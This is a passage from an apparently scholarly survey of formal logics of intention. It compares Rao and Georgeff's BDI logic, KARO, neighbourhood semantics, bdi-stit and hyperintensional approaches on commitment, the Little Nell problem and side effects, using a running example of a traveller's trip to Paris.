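Strong realism prevents agents from intending what they believe *cannot* happen, which is a weak version of the ban on believing that one's intention will fail. If Ana intends that she will inevitably be in Paris, then by closure she intends that being there be an option. By the two axioms she also believes that it is an option, and since her beliefs are consistent, she does not believe that she will inevitably never be there. However, no formula expresses the belief that she could go to Paris but won't, because a tree does not mark which of its branches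 will become actual, and BEL applies only to what is true of a tree at a moment.

The permission to intend without believing in success also holds in part. Ana can intend that she will inevitably be in Paris and believe only that she can be, because "inevitable" does not occur in O-formulas. But she cannot intend to be there while having no view on whether it is possible, which the thesis as stated seems to allow.

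In a companion paper, *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* (1991), Rao and Georgeff concede that their first logic models only a weak form of the thesis. They credit Cohen and Levesque with capturing some aspects of it faithfully. Realism fits both halves of the thesis for preference, because preferring an outcome rules out believing that it will not happen but does not require believing that it will. The simplified definition of intention fits less well, because it requires Ana to believe that some action of hers will get her to Paris.

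The companion paper combines ideas from both logics because Rao and Georgeff hold that theirs handles side effects better. Sadek's weak realism is the constraint that most closely matches the thesis. Under it, an agent cannot want something to be true while believing it is false, but neither believing something nor wanting it implies the other.

### Three commitment strategies

The axioms so far concern a single moment. For commitment over time, Rao and Georgeff use axioms of a common form. Let I abbreviate INTEND(inevitable(F p)), and let "x U y" mean that x holds until y does, or forever if y never does. Each strategy then has the axiom

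I → inevitable(I U *release*)

with its own release condition.

| Strategy | Release condition | When the agent may drop the intention |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(p) | Once it believes it has succeeded |
| Single-minded | BEL(p) ∨ ¬BEL(optional(F p)) | Also once it no longer believes success is open |
| Open-minded | BEL(p) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional(F p)) | Once it believes it has succeeded, or success is no longer an option it has as a goal |

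A further axiom rules out procrastination by requiring that the agent eventually stop intending whatever it intends. Unrestricted, this axiom is inconsistent with the rest of the logic, because the agent intends every logical truth at every moment and can never stop. Rao and Georgeff mention restricting the axiom to formulas about actions to allow for goals of keeping something as it is, but some restriction is needed anyway to avoid the inconsistency.

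With the axiom suitably restricted, a blindly committed agent inevitably comes to believe that it has succeeded, because it keeps the intention until it believes this and cannot keep it forever. If its beliefs are true, it succeeds. Rao and Georgeff consider this result less useful than one would like, since the proof never uses the assumption that agents act on their intentions. The agent could succeed without doing anything, as in Singh's example of snow in June.

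They therefore prove a second theorem, that a single-minded agent will come to believe it has succeeded if it performs only actions it intends and keeps its beliefs about the outcome along the way. The theorem relies on the axiom that if an agent intends to perform a basic action now, it does so, or at least tries to. Meyer and colleagues find that axiom rather strict, because an agent might sensibly put the action off.

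Rao and Georgeff equate Cohen and Levesque's fanatical agent with a single-minded agent whose beliefs are true, and the agent that has an escape condition with an open-minded agent whose beliefs are true. The match is loose, because the fanatical agent must believe the goal impossible before it gives up, whereas a single-minded agent only has to doubt that the goal is possible. An escape condition can also be any proposition, while an open-minded agent's only escape condition is the loss of the goal.

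### Little Nell

In 1982, the computer scientist Drew McDermott raised a problem about agents that are confident in their own plans. A villain has tied Little Nell to the railway tracks, and a train is coming. Dudley Doright believes he has time to save her and forms the intention to do so. Because he trusts his plan, he now believes she will be safe. But there is no point in intending to bring about what will happen anyway, so he drops the intention, and the train kills her.

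If time is linear, Dudley's belief that Nell will be safe rules out any future in which she dies. If time branches, he can believe that he saves her on one path and that she dies on others. Believing that her safety is possible does not release him from his intention under any of the three strategies. By the second theorem, he believes that he will save her if he does only what he intends and keeps his beliefs. But he can see that he may fail otherwise, for example by dropping the intention.

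In *The Little Nell Problem*, Thomason (2016) discusses an earlier solution by Andrew Haas, which also relies on several possible histories. On Haas's account, Dudley's reason for acting is that Nell *might* die. Thomason objects that people often reasonably drop intentions without being certain. For example, if Alex intends to buy beer for the weekend and a friend then says she will bring some, he can sensibly stay at home, even though there is a remote possibility that she will forget.

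This is awkward for Rao and Georgeff too. If Alex is single-minded and intends to buy beer, he has to keep that intention for as long as he believes he can buy it, whatever his friend brings. Branching time blocks Dudley's bad inference, but it does not help distinguish Dudley's case from Alex's.

Thomason's own rule, which uses a conditional, is that an agent should drop an intention if it believes the goal would come about even if it acted on no plan to achieve it. The rule has to cover all such plans, not just the current one, because Dudley might have two equally good routes to the tracks and be ready to take the second if he did not take the first. Nell would then be safe without the first plan, but that is no reason for him to drop it. The rule gives no definite answer when Dudley and a colleague each promise to save Nell if the other does not, though Thomason thinks common sense gives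 none either.

A program could approximate this rule by storing the reasons for its beliefs about the future, then checking whether its belief that the goal will be achieved depends on beliefs about its own intended actions. Dudley's belief that Nell will be safe depends on his intention to save her, so it cannot be a reason for dropping that intention. Alex's belief that there will be beer depends on his friend. The two cases differ in what the belief depends on, which Rao and Georgeff's three sets of trees do not represent.

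### The strike and cancellation tests

Let *train* and *paris* stand for the same outcomes as before, and suppose Ana starts out intending that both will inevitably come about.

| What Ana learns | Intention | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trains will run before Friday | *train* | must drop | must drop |
| No trains will run before Friday | *paris* | must keep | must keep while it is a goal |
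| The organisers have cancelled the talk | *train* | must keep | must keep while it is a goal |
| The organisers have cancelled the talk | *paris* | must keep | must keep while it is a goal |

When Ana hears of the strike, the commitment axioms permit her to give up the train, but only strong realism requires it. She no longer believes that going by train is possible, so it cannot be a goal and therefore cannot be an intention. If she were blindly committed, she would still have to keep the intention. The axioms for such an agent therefore contradict each other as soon as she hears of the strike, so the logic can describe her only in worlds where no such news reaches her.

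Ana still has to get to Paris. If she can now only fly or stay at home, any intention-accessible tree cut from a tree she believes possible must consist entirely of flights. This does not amount to an intention to fly, because strong realism also allows intention-accessible trees that correspond to nothing she believes possible, and those need not contain flights. The logic also does not describe how she looks for another route. Rao and Georgeff leave for later work how agents form intentions and how they modify them when circumstances change.

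The cancellation is harder to handle. Ana can still get to Paris and is not there yet, so if she is single-minded, she has to go. Including the talk in the intention does not help. Intentions are closed under logical consequence, so she also intends simply to be in Paris, and under the commitment axiom she must keep that intention when she drops the combined one.

If Ana is open-minded, she drops her intention exactly when she drops the goal. The release condition permits her to drop the intention once being in Paris is no longer one of her goals, and the axiom linking intention to goal then requires it. But no axiom makes her drop the goal when the talk is cancelled. Strong realism removes a goal only when the agent stops believing that it is open, and the cancellation does not affect whether Ana can get to Paris. The modeller therefore has to supply a new set of goal-accessible trees by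 hand. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, the modeller at least wrote down an escape condition in advance, whereas here there is no prior record that Ana's goal was connected to the talk.

Thomason lists seven grounds for dropping an intention, including new information that removes the reason for desiring the goal and the loss of a belief that crucially supports the intention. The single-minded strategy lets an agent drop an intention only when it has succeeded or no longer has any prospect of success. The open-minded strategy allows the other grounds but doesn't specify when they apply.

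Rao and Georgeff are particularly interested in a mixed agent that is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. It can change its ends but does not reconsider the means it has settled on. This works badly for Ana, because after the cancellation she would have to keep her intention to go by train and, by closure, her intention to be in Paris. Such an agent violates Singh's principle that an agent should not be more committed to its means than to its ends.

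### The logic and working agent programs

Rao wrote in 1996 that there was still a "large gap between theory and practice". Proving theorems or checking models in such expressive logics was too complex, so the programs used beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures rather than modal operators. He proposed a programming language, AgentSpeak(L), as a simplified version of one of these systems. In *Decision procedures for BDI logics* (1998), Rao and Georgeff added that most formal theories of agents lacked a complete set of axioms, which left it unclear how they could help anyone build an agent. Their own 1991 paper had set aside the question of completeness.

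One can still compare a program with the logic. In *Proving BDI properties of agent-oriented programming languages*, Bordini and Moreira define belief, desire and intention for AgentSpeak(L) agents in terms of how their programs run. They then check whether these agents satisfy each of nine principles that Rao and Georgeff drew from the asymmetry thesis.

Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, treat the philosophical theory, the logic and the implementations as three perspectives on the same model. In most implementations, an agent selects ready-made plans rather than working out its own. In each cycle of the program, one function revises the agent's beliefs using new input, another generates desires from the revised beliefs and the current intentions, and a filter turns the achievable desires into intentions. Such a program therefore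 has a step from beliefs to desires, which the 1991 logic lacks. After learning of the cancellation, it might not generate the desire to be in Paris on the next cycle, depending on how its designers wrote the function that generates desires.

Agiollo and Omicini surveyed 98 papers that combine machine learning with agents of this or a similar design. Half of the papers use large language models. Only seven of the 98 deal with belief revision, and most of those cover turning sensor readings into beliefs but not resolving conflicts between new beliefs and old ones.

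## KARO: goals limited to what the agent is able to achieve

KARO (knowledge, ability, result and opportunity), a framework from Utrecht University in the 1990s, requires that an agent could achieve its goals by its own actions. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, by contrast, an agent can have an outcome as a goal if it believes the outcome occurs in some possible future, whoever brings it about. In *Formalising Abilities and Opportunities of Agents*, van Linder, van der Hoek and Meyer reason that agents are first of all things that act, so they begin with dynamic logic and add knowledge and ability. Later versions of KARO also have operators for belief and desire.

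### Ability and opportunity

An agent's abilities are its internal physical, mental and moral capacities. An opportunity is external, and is often just the absence of obstacles. A rail strike takes away Ana's opportunity to go by train without affecting her ability to travel. If she suddenly falls too ill to travel, she loses the ability but still has the opportunity. Van Linder and colleagues assume that abilities are reliable, so an agent that is able to do something succeeds whenever it takes the opportunity.

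KARO's notion of a result is deliberately simple. Anything that holds after an action counts as one of its results, whether or not the action caused it. Herzig and Lorini's example against Cohen and Levesque, in which a person has breakfast just before sunrise, is also a problem for KARO, because sunrise counts as a result of breakfast.

### From opportunity to possible intention

Meyer and colleagues define intention in six steps. In the table, *a* is an action and *p* is an outcome. As before, Poss(a, p) means that some way of carrying out *a* ends in a state where *p* holds.

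| Notion | Definition | Ana's journey |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Opp(a) = Poss(a, true) | Circumstances let her take the train |
| Practical possibility | Prac(a, p) = Able(a) ∧ Opp(a) ∧ Poss(a, p) | She is also able to take it, and it would get her to Paris |
| Can | Can(a, p) = Know Prac(a, p) | She knows all this |
| Realisability | Real p = Prac(a₁; …; aₙ, p) for some sequence of basic actions | Some sequence of actions open to her ends in Paris |
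| Goal | Goal p = ¬p ∧ Desire p ∧ Real p | She is not in Paris, wants to be, and could get there |
| Possible intention | PInt(a, p) = Can(a, p) ∧ Know Goal p | She knows that the train would get her there and that being there is a goal of hers |

Opportunity appears in the second definition only for emphasis, since Poss(a, p) already implies it. Poss also allows an action to have several outcomes, so Ana would still have the practical possibility of reaching Paris by a train that might break down at the border. Van Linder and colleagues avoid this by assuming that every action has at most one outcome.

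Knowledge in KARO is true and fully introspective. The worlds compatible with what Ana believes are among those compatible with what she knows, so she believes whatever she knows. No such condition links desire to belief or knowledge, so she can want what she believes impossible. She also may not know what she wants, which is why the last definition requires her to know that the outcome is a goal.

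A fuller version of the theory, given by Van Linder, Meyer and van der Hoek in *Formalising Motivational Attitudes of Agents Using the KARO Framework*, starts from wishes and adds the condition that a wish becomes a goal only if the agent has selected it. Without this condition, goals inherit much of the closure of desire under logical consequence. If giving a talk in Paris is a goal of Ana's, then so is being in Paris, because she desires it by closure, has not achieved it, and would achieve it by the same actions. The selection condition makes being in Paris a separate goal only if she selects it too.

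### Goals that depend on the facts

Under this definition, Ana's goals depend on what she desires and what is actually the case, not on what she believes or knows. Suppose she wants to arrive by train but wrongly believes that no train runs. Arriving by train is still one of her goals, because she has the ability and opportunity to take the train and it would get her there. Cohen and Levesque's realism and Rao and Georgeff's strong realism would both rule out this goal.

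Her mistake matters only at the last step. If she knew that trains ran, she would also believe it, and her beliefs would be inconsistent. So she does not know it, and although arriving by train is one of her goals, taking a train is not a possible intention of hers. This fits how she would act, since she would stay away from the station.

KARO has more difficulty with the opposite mistake, where an agent believes she can achieve something that she cannot. Suppose the train drivers have called a strike and Ana, who has not heard, packs her bag and sets off for the station. Arriving by train is not realisable, so it is not a goal. Since nobody can know what is false, she cannot know that it is a goal or that the train will take her anywhere. By KARO's definitions, she does not even possibly intend to take the train, although anyone watching her would say that she intends to.

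If the definitions of "can" and possible intention used belief instead of knowledge, Ana, on her way to the station, would intend to take the train, as she should. But KARO would no longer guarantee that an agent's possible intentions rest on actions that really could have the intended result. This guarantee may be useful to a designer who wants artificial agents to have sound plans, but it seriously restricts an account of which beliefs support a goal, because a false belief can support a goal just as well as a true one.

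### Committing and uncommitting

An agent can have several possible intentions at once. If Ana knows that both the train and the plane would get her to Paris, taking the train and taking the plane are both possible intentions for her. She settles on one by performing a special action, *commit*, which puts it on her agenda, and she can remove it with another, *uncommit*. These actions change only her commitments, and each has its own conditions of opportunity and ability.

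| Action | Ana has the opportunity if | Ana has the ability if |
|---|---|---|
| commit(a) | she possibly intends *a* for the sake of some goal | her agenda is empty |
| uncommit(a) | she is committed to *a* | she does not possibly intend *a* for the sake of any goal |

Van Linder and colleagues present the first row as a simple form of practical reasoning. In the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright's version, an agent intends an outcome, thinks it must do a certain action to achieve it, and so intends the action. KARO has a weaker premise, since the agent only has to know that the action would be enough. The conclusion is also weaker, since the agent gets the opportunity to commit to the action but does not have to take it. The weaker premise supports only this weaker conclusion, because Ana may have two sufficient ways of getting to Paris and no reason to use both.

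The main theorem about persistence follows from the second row. As long as an agent possibly intends an action, it is unable to uncommit from it. The agent always has the opportunity to uncommit but lacks the ability, which van Linder and colleagues describe as a moral one. A loyal agent cannot bring itself to abandon an action that it knows would achieve one of its goals.

An agent can make a commitment only when its agenda is empty, so it can have only one commitment at a time. Van Linder and colleagues adopt this requirement because it is unclear how an agent should carry out two commitments, together or in some order, and they note that the framework would allow other choices. The requirement makes KARO a poor fit for Bratman's partial plans. Once Ana has committed to the train, she can add dinner with a friend in Paris only by dropping that commitment and committing to a longer sequence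 that includes both.

### Persistence without an unlimited future

Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals and Rao and Georgeff's commitment axioms both depend on what happens later. In KARO, persistence depends only on the present, namely on whether Ana still possibly intends what is on her agenda.

Meyer and colleagues consider this much easier to compute. They cite work that matched GOAL, an agent programming language, almost exactly with Cohen and Levesque's logic. The main thing GOAL could not express was the persistence of intentions.

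The advantage is smaller than it first appears. An outcome is a goal only if it is realisable, and realisability covers sequences of actions of any finite length. Deciding whether an outcome is one of Ana's goals therefore still involves an unlimited future, but only as what she could do rather than what she will do.

KARO also omits how commitment affects behaviour. Van Linder and colleagues leave an operator for the action an agent actually performs next to future work. Without it, the logic cannot express how Ana's commitments relate to what she does, so it allows her to keep the train on her agenda all week and never leave the house. Rao and Georgeff could at least prove that a certain kind of agent will come to believe it has succeeded.

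In the fuller version, committing to a sequence of actions adds the remaining steps to the agenda of each state Ana will reach by carrying out the earlier ones. If she makes an unplanned stop to buy a present, she enters a state this rule does not cover, so the modeller has to decide whether she is still committed to the rest of the journey.

### The strike and the cancellation

Suppose Ana is committed to taking the train and being in Paris is one of her goals.

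| What happens | Can she uncommit from the train? | Is being in Paris still a goal? |
|---|---|---|
| A strike stops all trains | yes | yes, because she can fly |
| The organisers cancel the talk | no | yes |
| They cancel it, and the modeller removes her desire to be in Paris | yes, unless the train serves another goal she knows she has | no |

The strike removes her opportunity to take the train. She can no longer know that she has it, so "can" fails for the train whatever the outcome, and she no longer possibly intends to take it. She is then free to uncommit but not required to, and in Meyer and colleagues' version the train stays on her agenda until she does. If she knows that she can fly, she possibly intends to fly, and once her agenda is empty she can commit to that. KARO derives her freedom to switch to the plane from her goal and her knowledge of the means, which neither of the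 earlier logics did. It does not describe how she would look for a flight she did not already know about.

Oddly, the strike makes her able to uncommit even if she hasn't heard about it. She stops knowing that she can take the train as soon as this is no longer true. Since knowledge in KARO obeys negative introspection, she then knows that she lacks this knowledge, and so she knows that she is able to uncommit. KARO's action for taking in news, *revise*, changes her beliefs. But the definitions of "can" and possible intention refer only to knowledge, so the revision by itself doesn't affect what she may drop.

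KARO does better when Ana plans for a strike in advance. If a rumour has left her unsure whether trains will run, she does not know that the train will get her to Paris, so she cannot commit to taking it. But she can commit to the conditional action of taking the train if trains run and flying otherwise, provided she knows that one or the other would work. If she then finds out that no trains run, Meyer and colleagues' laws for conditional actions imply that she is committed to checking that no trains run and then flying, so she does not have to uncommit from anything.

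The cancellation alone changes none of the conditions in the table of definitions. Ana still wants to be in Paris, is not there, and knows that the train would take her, so she is unable to uncommit. The modeller has to remove her desire to be in Paris by hand. KARO then gives the qualified answer that the test calls for. If Ana also wants to see a friend in Paris, and knows the train would serve that goal, she has to stay committed to the train. Otherwise she is free to stay at home. The agenda does not record which goal she adopted the action for, so any known goal that the action would achieve is enough to keep it there.

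Building the purpose into the goal might avoid the manual change. In the fuller version, Ana could select only the wish to give the talk in Paris, and commit to taking the train and then speaking. When the organisers cancel, no action of hers results in a talk, so the goal disappears and she can uncommit without changing her wishes.

This works, but it undermines the persistence theorem. Taking the train does not by itself achieve the only goal Ana has selected, so she does not possibly intend it as a separate action. She can therefore uncommit from it at any time, even while the talk is still on. Under van Linder and colleagues' definition, uncommitting from a first step also deletes every longer sequence that begins with it, so she would lose the whole plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theorem as protecting any action involved in some possible intention, but the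 formula protects only an action that achieves a goal on its own. If Ana also selects being in Paris as a goal, the formula protects the train journey, but then the cancellation of the talk no longer releases her from it.

KARO therefore represents some of the beliefs that support a goal, provided those beliefs amount to knowledge. Ana must know that trains run, that she is able to take the train, that it will get her to Paris, and that she is not there already. KARO does not represent her motive, because nothing in it connects her desire to be in Paris with her belief that the talk is scheduled. It does not rank her goals either. Van Linder and colleagues require each selected wish to be achievable separately, so she can have two goals that she could not achieve together, and the logic does not determine which she should give up. An action's price or duration matters only if it makes the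 action impossible. If the fare triples but she still has the money, or a much quicker flight becomes available, she still knows that the train would get her to Paris and cannot uncommit from taking it.

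## Side effects: telling what is intended from what is merely foreseen

A patient may intend to have a tooth filled and be sure that it will hurt, without intending to be in pain. Likewise, in the tiredness test, Ana intends to take the train and believes that the journey will tire her, but does not intend to be tired. In general, an agent who intends p and believes that p will bring about q need not intend q. Many logics of intention imply that the agent does intend q, which logicians call the side-effect problem.

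### How accessible worlds bring the side effect in

Suppose that Ana intends whatever holds in every one of her intention-accessible worlds, and that all of these worlds are compatible with her beliefs. She then intends to be tired:

1. She intends to arrive by train, so she arrives by train in every intention-accessible world.
2. She believes that if she arrives by train she will arrive tired, so she is tired in every world compatible with her beliefs in which she arrives by train.
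3. Every intention-accessible world is compatible with her beliefs.
4. She therefore arrives tired in every intention-accessible world, and so she intends to arrive tired.

The third step applies Cohen and Levesque's realism to intention. Rao and Georgeff do not assume it. Their strong realism allows extra intention-accessible trees that do not match anything Ana believes possible. If she arrives fresh by train in one of those trees, she does not intend to arrive tired. Sadek's weak realism also allows this, and so does KARO, where no condition links desire to belief.

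A natural reading of the extra tree is that Ana does not expect to arrive fresh, but a fresh arrival would satisfy her intention as well as a tired one. However, these logics allow such a tree but do not require one, so they are equally compatible with Ana intending to be tired.

In their companion paper, Rao and Georgeff claim that their logic solves all the side-effect problems and that Cohen and Levesque's does not. This claim can only concern consequences that depend on the agent's beliefs. If q follows logically from p, then q holds in every world where p holds, whether or not the agent believes that world is possible. The argument therefore works without its third step, and rejecting realism does not block it.

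### Cohen and Levesque: a belief that may lapse

Cohen and Levesque accept the third step for preference, so Ana prefers to arrive tired. They block the argument at the next stage, where a preference becomes an intention. They count it as a merit of their theory that agents need not intend all the side effects they foresee.

Meyer and colleagues express this result by noting that the formula B(p → q) → (Intend p → Intend q) is not valid. This is a weak test, because the belief in the formula concerns only the present moment, and p → q is true whenever p is false. An agent who intends p believes that p is currently false, so it believes p → q for any q. If the formula were valid, an agent with a single intention would have to intend everything. The relevant belief is BG(p → q), that from now on p never holds without q.

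Let *tired* mean that Ana has arrived in Paris tired, and suppose she believes she will never arrive by train without arriving tired. By realism, she arrives tired in all her preferred histories. She also believes that she has not arrived yet, so *tired* is an achievement goal of hers. To be an intention, it must also be persistent, which means she may not lose it until she believes that she has achieved it or that she never will.

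Suppose that on Wednesday Ana reads about the train's quiet carriages and no longer expects to be tired. She now arrives fresh in some of her preferred histories, so arriving tired is no longer one of her goals. She lost that goal without believing that she had arrived tired or that she never would. The goal was therefore not persistent on Monday, and she did not intend to be tired.

If the belief never lapses, the definitions usually give the opposite result. As long as Ana prefers to arrive by train, she prefers to arrive tired, and when she believes she has arrived by train, she also believes she has arrived tired. If she keeps the goal of arriving by train until she arrives, and is sure until then that she has not arrived, she keeps the goal of arriving tired for exactly as long. In the simplified definition, an intention also requires her to believe that some action of hers will bring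 about the outcome. She believes that taking the train will make her arrive tired, so under this definition she intends to arrive tired.

The proviso about keeping the goal has the odd consequence that whether Ana intended on Monday to be tired can depend on whether the drivers strike on Wednesday. Suppose they do strike, and she decides to fly without knowing whether the flight will tire her. She loses the goal of arriving tired without believing it to be unattainable, so it was not persistent. Adding an escape condition removes this dependence but makes the side-effect problem worse. Arriving tired is a persistent goal relative to the condition that she has given up the train, whether or not the drivers strike.

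An agent in this logic always believes every logical truth, so if q follows logically from p, the agent never stops believing that p never holds without q. Logical consequences therefore behave like side effects the agent always expects. One useful exception is a consequence the agent believes is already true, because it cannot be an achievement goal. For example, a patient who wants to have recovered from an illness already believes that he has been ill, so having been ill cannot be one of his achievement goals. Logical equivalents allow no exceptions. If p and q are true at exactly the same moments of the same histories, every clause of the definition holds for p just when it holds for q, so the agent intends both or neither.

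The possible lapse of a belief is hard to accept as the reason Ana does not intend to be tired, because a traveller who has always found trains tiring, and will always expect them to be, does not intend to be tired either. Bratman's theory explains this traveller's case without looking ahead, because her expectation of being tired plays none of the roles of an intention in her planning. We can also test whether she intends to be tired by asking what she would do if she stopped expecting the train to tire her. She would not look for another way to become tired, and this is true even if her belief never changes. Cohen and Levesque's definition depends only on what actually happens, so it gives the right answer only when the belief lapses or another event, such as the strike, separates the two goals.

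### Listing what the agent intends

Konolige and Pollack (1993), in *A Representationalist Theory of Intention*, attribute the problem to the use of normal modal logics, which treat an attitude as truth in every accessible world. They propose a model that represents the agent's cognitive state more directly. It lists each intention separately and identifies it by the set of worlds in which its content is true. The worlds in which Ana arrives by train are a different set from those in which she arrives tired, so the model can include an intention to arrive by train without an intention to arrive tired. Konolige and Pollack argue that this model is simpler than a normal modal logic. It can also represent one intention as a means to another.

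Neighbourhood semantics uses sets of worlds in a similar way. It gives each world a list of these sets, called neighbourhoods, and the agent intends p at a world when the set of all worlds where p is true is on that world's list. The logician can then choose the laws of intention one at a time by placing conditions on the lists.

Su, Sattar and colleagues (2007), in *A Modal Logic for Beliefs and Pro Attitudes*, use this method for goals, intentions and desires together. They give a complete set of axioms and show how to derive such lists from probabilistic programs with utilities. According to Meyer and colleagues, this logic keeps the law that an agent who believes p does not prefer ¬p, while avoiding the side-effect problem. The drawback is that preferring "p and q" no longer implies preferring p and preferring q.

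This limitation has an advantage in the case of Ana's journey. In Cohen and Levesque's logic and in Rao and Georgeff's, the goal "to be in Paris and give the talk there" implied a separate goal of being in Paris, which could remain after the talk was cancelled. In Su and colleagues' logic, Ana can prefer the combination without preferring to be in Paris by itself. When she learns of the cancellation, she believes the combination will not happen, so she no longer prefers it, and no separate preference for being in Paris need remain. But the logic also does not guarantee that she wants to be in Paris while the talk is still on, so it cannot be relied on to explain why she buys a ticket.

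#### bdi-stit

Caroline Semmling and Heinrich Wansing add neighbourhoods for belief, desire and intention to a logic with the operator "the agent sees to it that". They call the result bdi-stit and deliberately make its laws weak. Meyer and colleagues describe three conditions on the lists:

- The empty set is on none of them, so the agent does not believe, desire or intend a contradiction.
- If a set is on a list, so is every larger set that contains it.
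- Any two sets on the intention list have at least one member in common, so the agent never intends both p and ¬p.

By the second condition, an agent who intends p also intends "p or q" for any q, because "p or q" is true wherever p is. If Ana intends to take the train, she also intends to take the train or stay in bed. This sounds odd, but she doesn't have to do anything extra, since taking the train already fulfils the weaker intention.

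The condition also means that agents in bdi-stit intend all the logical consequences of each of their intentions. If q follows logically from p, then "p or q" is equivalent to q, so an agent who intends p also intends q. Agents need not intend consequences that they only believe will follow. As long as the model contains some state in which Ana arrives by train and is not tired, the set for *train* is not contained in the set for *tired*. She can then intend the first without the second, and so pass the tiredness test, whatever she believes about the journey.

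The third condition compares intentions only in pairs, which leaves room for conflicts among three. Suppose Ana intends to go to Paris, intends that if she goes she will stay the night there, and intends not to stay the night there. Any two of these can be true together:

| Two of Ana's intentions | How she could fulfil both |
|---|---|
| To go; to stay the night if she goes | She goes and stays the night |
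| To go; not to stay the night | She goes and returns the same evening |
| To stay the night if she goes; not to stay the night | She does not go |

She cannot fulfil all three intentions, but bdi-stit allows her to have them. In a normal modal logic she would also intend their conjunction, which is a contradiction, and law D rules out intending a contradiction. Bdi-stit has no law that combines two intentions into one. Meyer and colleagues point out that one could require any finite number of intended sets to have a member in common, but they do not know how to axiomatize this requirement.

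None of the three conditions links the intention list to the belief list either. Ana can believe that no trains will run and still intend to take one. In this logic, expected outcomes need not count as intended, partly because beliefs have no effect on intentions.

### Intentions as answers to a decision problem

All these logics treat logically equivalent sentences alike. Neighbourhood semantics does so because equivalent sentences are true in the same worlds. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, argue that someone can intend one thing without intending another that is logically equivalent to it. A logic that allows this is called hyperintensional.

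Khaitovich and Özgün give two reasons why an agent may fail to intend a consequence of what it intends. One is ignorance. Someone who intends to keep a vegan diet may not intend to avoid cysteine, because he doesn't know what it is. The other, taken from Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein, is a control constraint, which says that an agent can intend only what it believes it has control over. Ignorance doesn't explain why the dentist's patient doesn't intend the pain, since the patient knows that the filling will hurt. For the same reason, Khaitovich and Özgün reject solutions that use an awareness operator like Fagin and Halpern's, since people are often aware of the side effects they do not intend.

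The control constraint also allows someone to intend one of two equivalent outcomes without intending the other. In one example, a patient will certainly lose his teeth without treatment and has a 50% chance of losing them with it. When he agrees to the treatment, he intends a 50% chance of saving his teeth but does not intend a 50% chance of losing them. In another example, a monarch spends all tax money on official ceremonies, so a citizen pays her taxes if and only if her taxes fund ceremonies. She knows this, but may intend only to pay her taxes.

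#### Dividing the worlds into options

Beddor and Goldstein proposed in 2023 that an agent's intentions are solutions to a decision problem, the question of what to do. They represent the problem by dividing all possible worlds into non-overlapping cells, one for each option the agent is considering. Each cell is a complete solution, and any union of cells is a partial one. In their first version, an agent intends p if p is true in all the worlds that satisfy its intentions and p is a partial solution to its decision problem.

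Suppose Ana is choosing between the train, the plane and staying at home. If the train always tires her and the plane sometimes does, the worlds in which she is tired include only part of the plane cell. They are not a union of cells, so she does not intend to be tired. If the train always tires her but the plane and staying at home never do, the worlds in which she is tired are exactly the train cell, and she intends to be tired when she takes the train. But whether she intends this should not depend on whether the plane might tire her.

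Beddor and Goldstein's second version compares the subject matter of a sentence with the decision problem. It separates some equivalent sentences, but Khaitovich and Özgün show that it still treats two simple sentences alike if they are true in the same worlds. In their example, a clerk at a station with two platforms has 48 tickets, one for each platform and hour of the day. A customer asks for the train with the code (2;13), which leaves platform 2 at 13:00. The clerk knows what the code means but cares only about finding the right ticket. She does not intend that the customer leave from platform 2 or at 13:00. The partition model implies that she intends both, because "a ticket for platform 2" is a union of cells in her decision problem.

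#### Decision problems without cells

Khaitovich and Özgün therefore treat decision problems as basic objects with no internal structure. Two problems can be combined into a larger one, and a problem a is part of a problem b if combining them gives b. A function s assigns to each simple sentence the set of problems that the sentence would partly solve. Whatever partly solves a problem also partly solves any larger problem that contains it.

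Each world w has a set R(w) of worlds that satisfy the agent's intentions, and a problem f(w) that the agent is trying to solve. The definition of intention, written I, then has two parts:

Iα is true at w if and only if α is true at every world in R(w), and f(w) belongs to s(α)

The first part is an ordinary accessible-worlds condition, and the second filters its results. A negation solves the same problems as the sentence it negates, because both settle the same question. A disjunction solves a problem only if both of its parts do. A conjunction solves a problem only if the problem combines two others, one solved by each part. Given the rule about larger problems, this also means that both parts must solve the combined problem. So a compound sentence passes the filter exactly when every simple sentence in it does.

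A small model shows that an agent can intend one sentence without intending another that is true in exactly the same worlds. The model has a single world, in which p and q are both true, and three problems: a, b and the combination of the two. Neither a nor b is part of the other. The sentence p solves a but not b, q solves b but not a, and each partly solves the combination. An agent working on a therefore intends p but not q.

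The logic also has positive laws. In the table, φ̄ stands for the conjunction of "p or not p" for every simple sentence p in φ. This conjunction is always true, so intending φ̄ only means that φ is relevant to the agent's decision problem. The box ⊞ means "in every possible world".

| Law | Formula |
|---|---|
| Trivial intention | I⊤, where ⊤ is a tautology with no subject matter |
| Relevance | Iφ → Iφ̄ |
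| Consistency | Iφ → ¬I¬φ |
| Agglomeration | (Iφ ∧ Iψ) ↔ I(φ ∧ ψ) |
| Restricted closure | ⊞(ψ → φ) → ((Iψ ∧ Iφ̄) → Iφ) |

These axioms are complete when combined with standard laws for ⊞ and propositional logic. They rule out the three conflicting intentions that bdi-stit allows, because Ana would also have to intend their conjunction, which is true in no world. Intending p no longer implies intending "p or q", since q may be irrelevant to the problem. But by restricted closure, an agent that intends p also intends any necessary consequence of p that is relevant to its decision.

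Ana's problem is how to get to Paris, and taking the train solves it. She does not intend to be tired, because being tired does not help solve that problem, even if the train tires her in every possible world and she never doubts that it will.

This answer is less secure if Ana considers flying in order to arrive rested, but takes the train because it is cheaper. If arriving rested was one of the things she was deciding about, then arriving rested and arriving tired each solve part of her decision problem, so by restricted closure she intends to arrive tired. The control constraint doesn't block this result, because she could have arrived rested by flying. The modeller can avoid the result by treating rest as a consideration in her choice and not as part of its solution. But then the modeller has already decided what she aims at and what she merely takes into account, and the logic only records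 that decision. Khaitovich and Özgün leave a formal account of control to later work.

### Aims and the beliefs behind them

The finer-grained logics can describe Ana's aim more exactly than the earlier logics. The hyperintensional logic can also distinguish her from the traveller who goes to Paris for the food. Both might take the same train in the same worlds, but Ana's decision problem is how to give her talk, while the other traveller's is where to eat. The logic represents this difference even before anyone cancels anything, which accessible worlds alone could not do.

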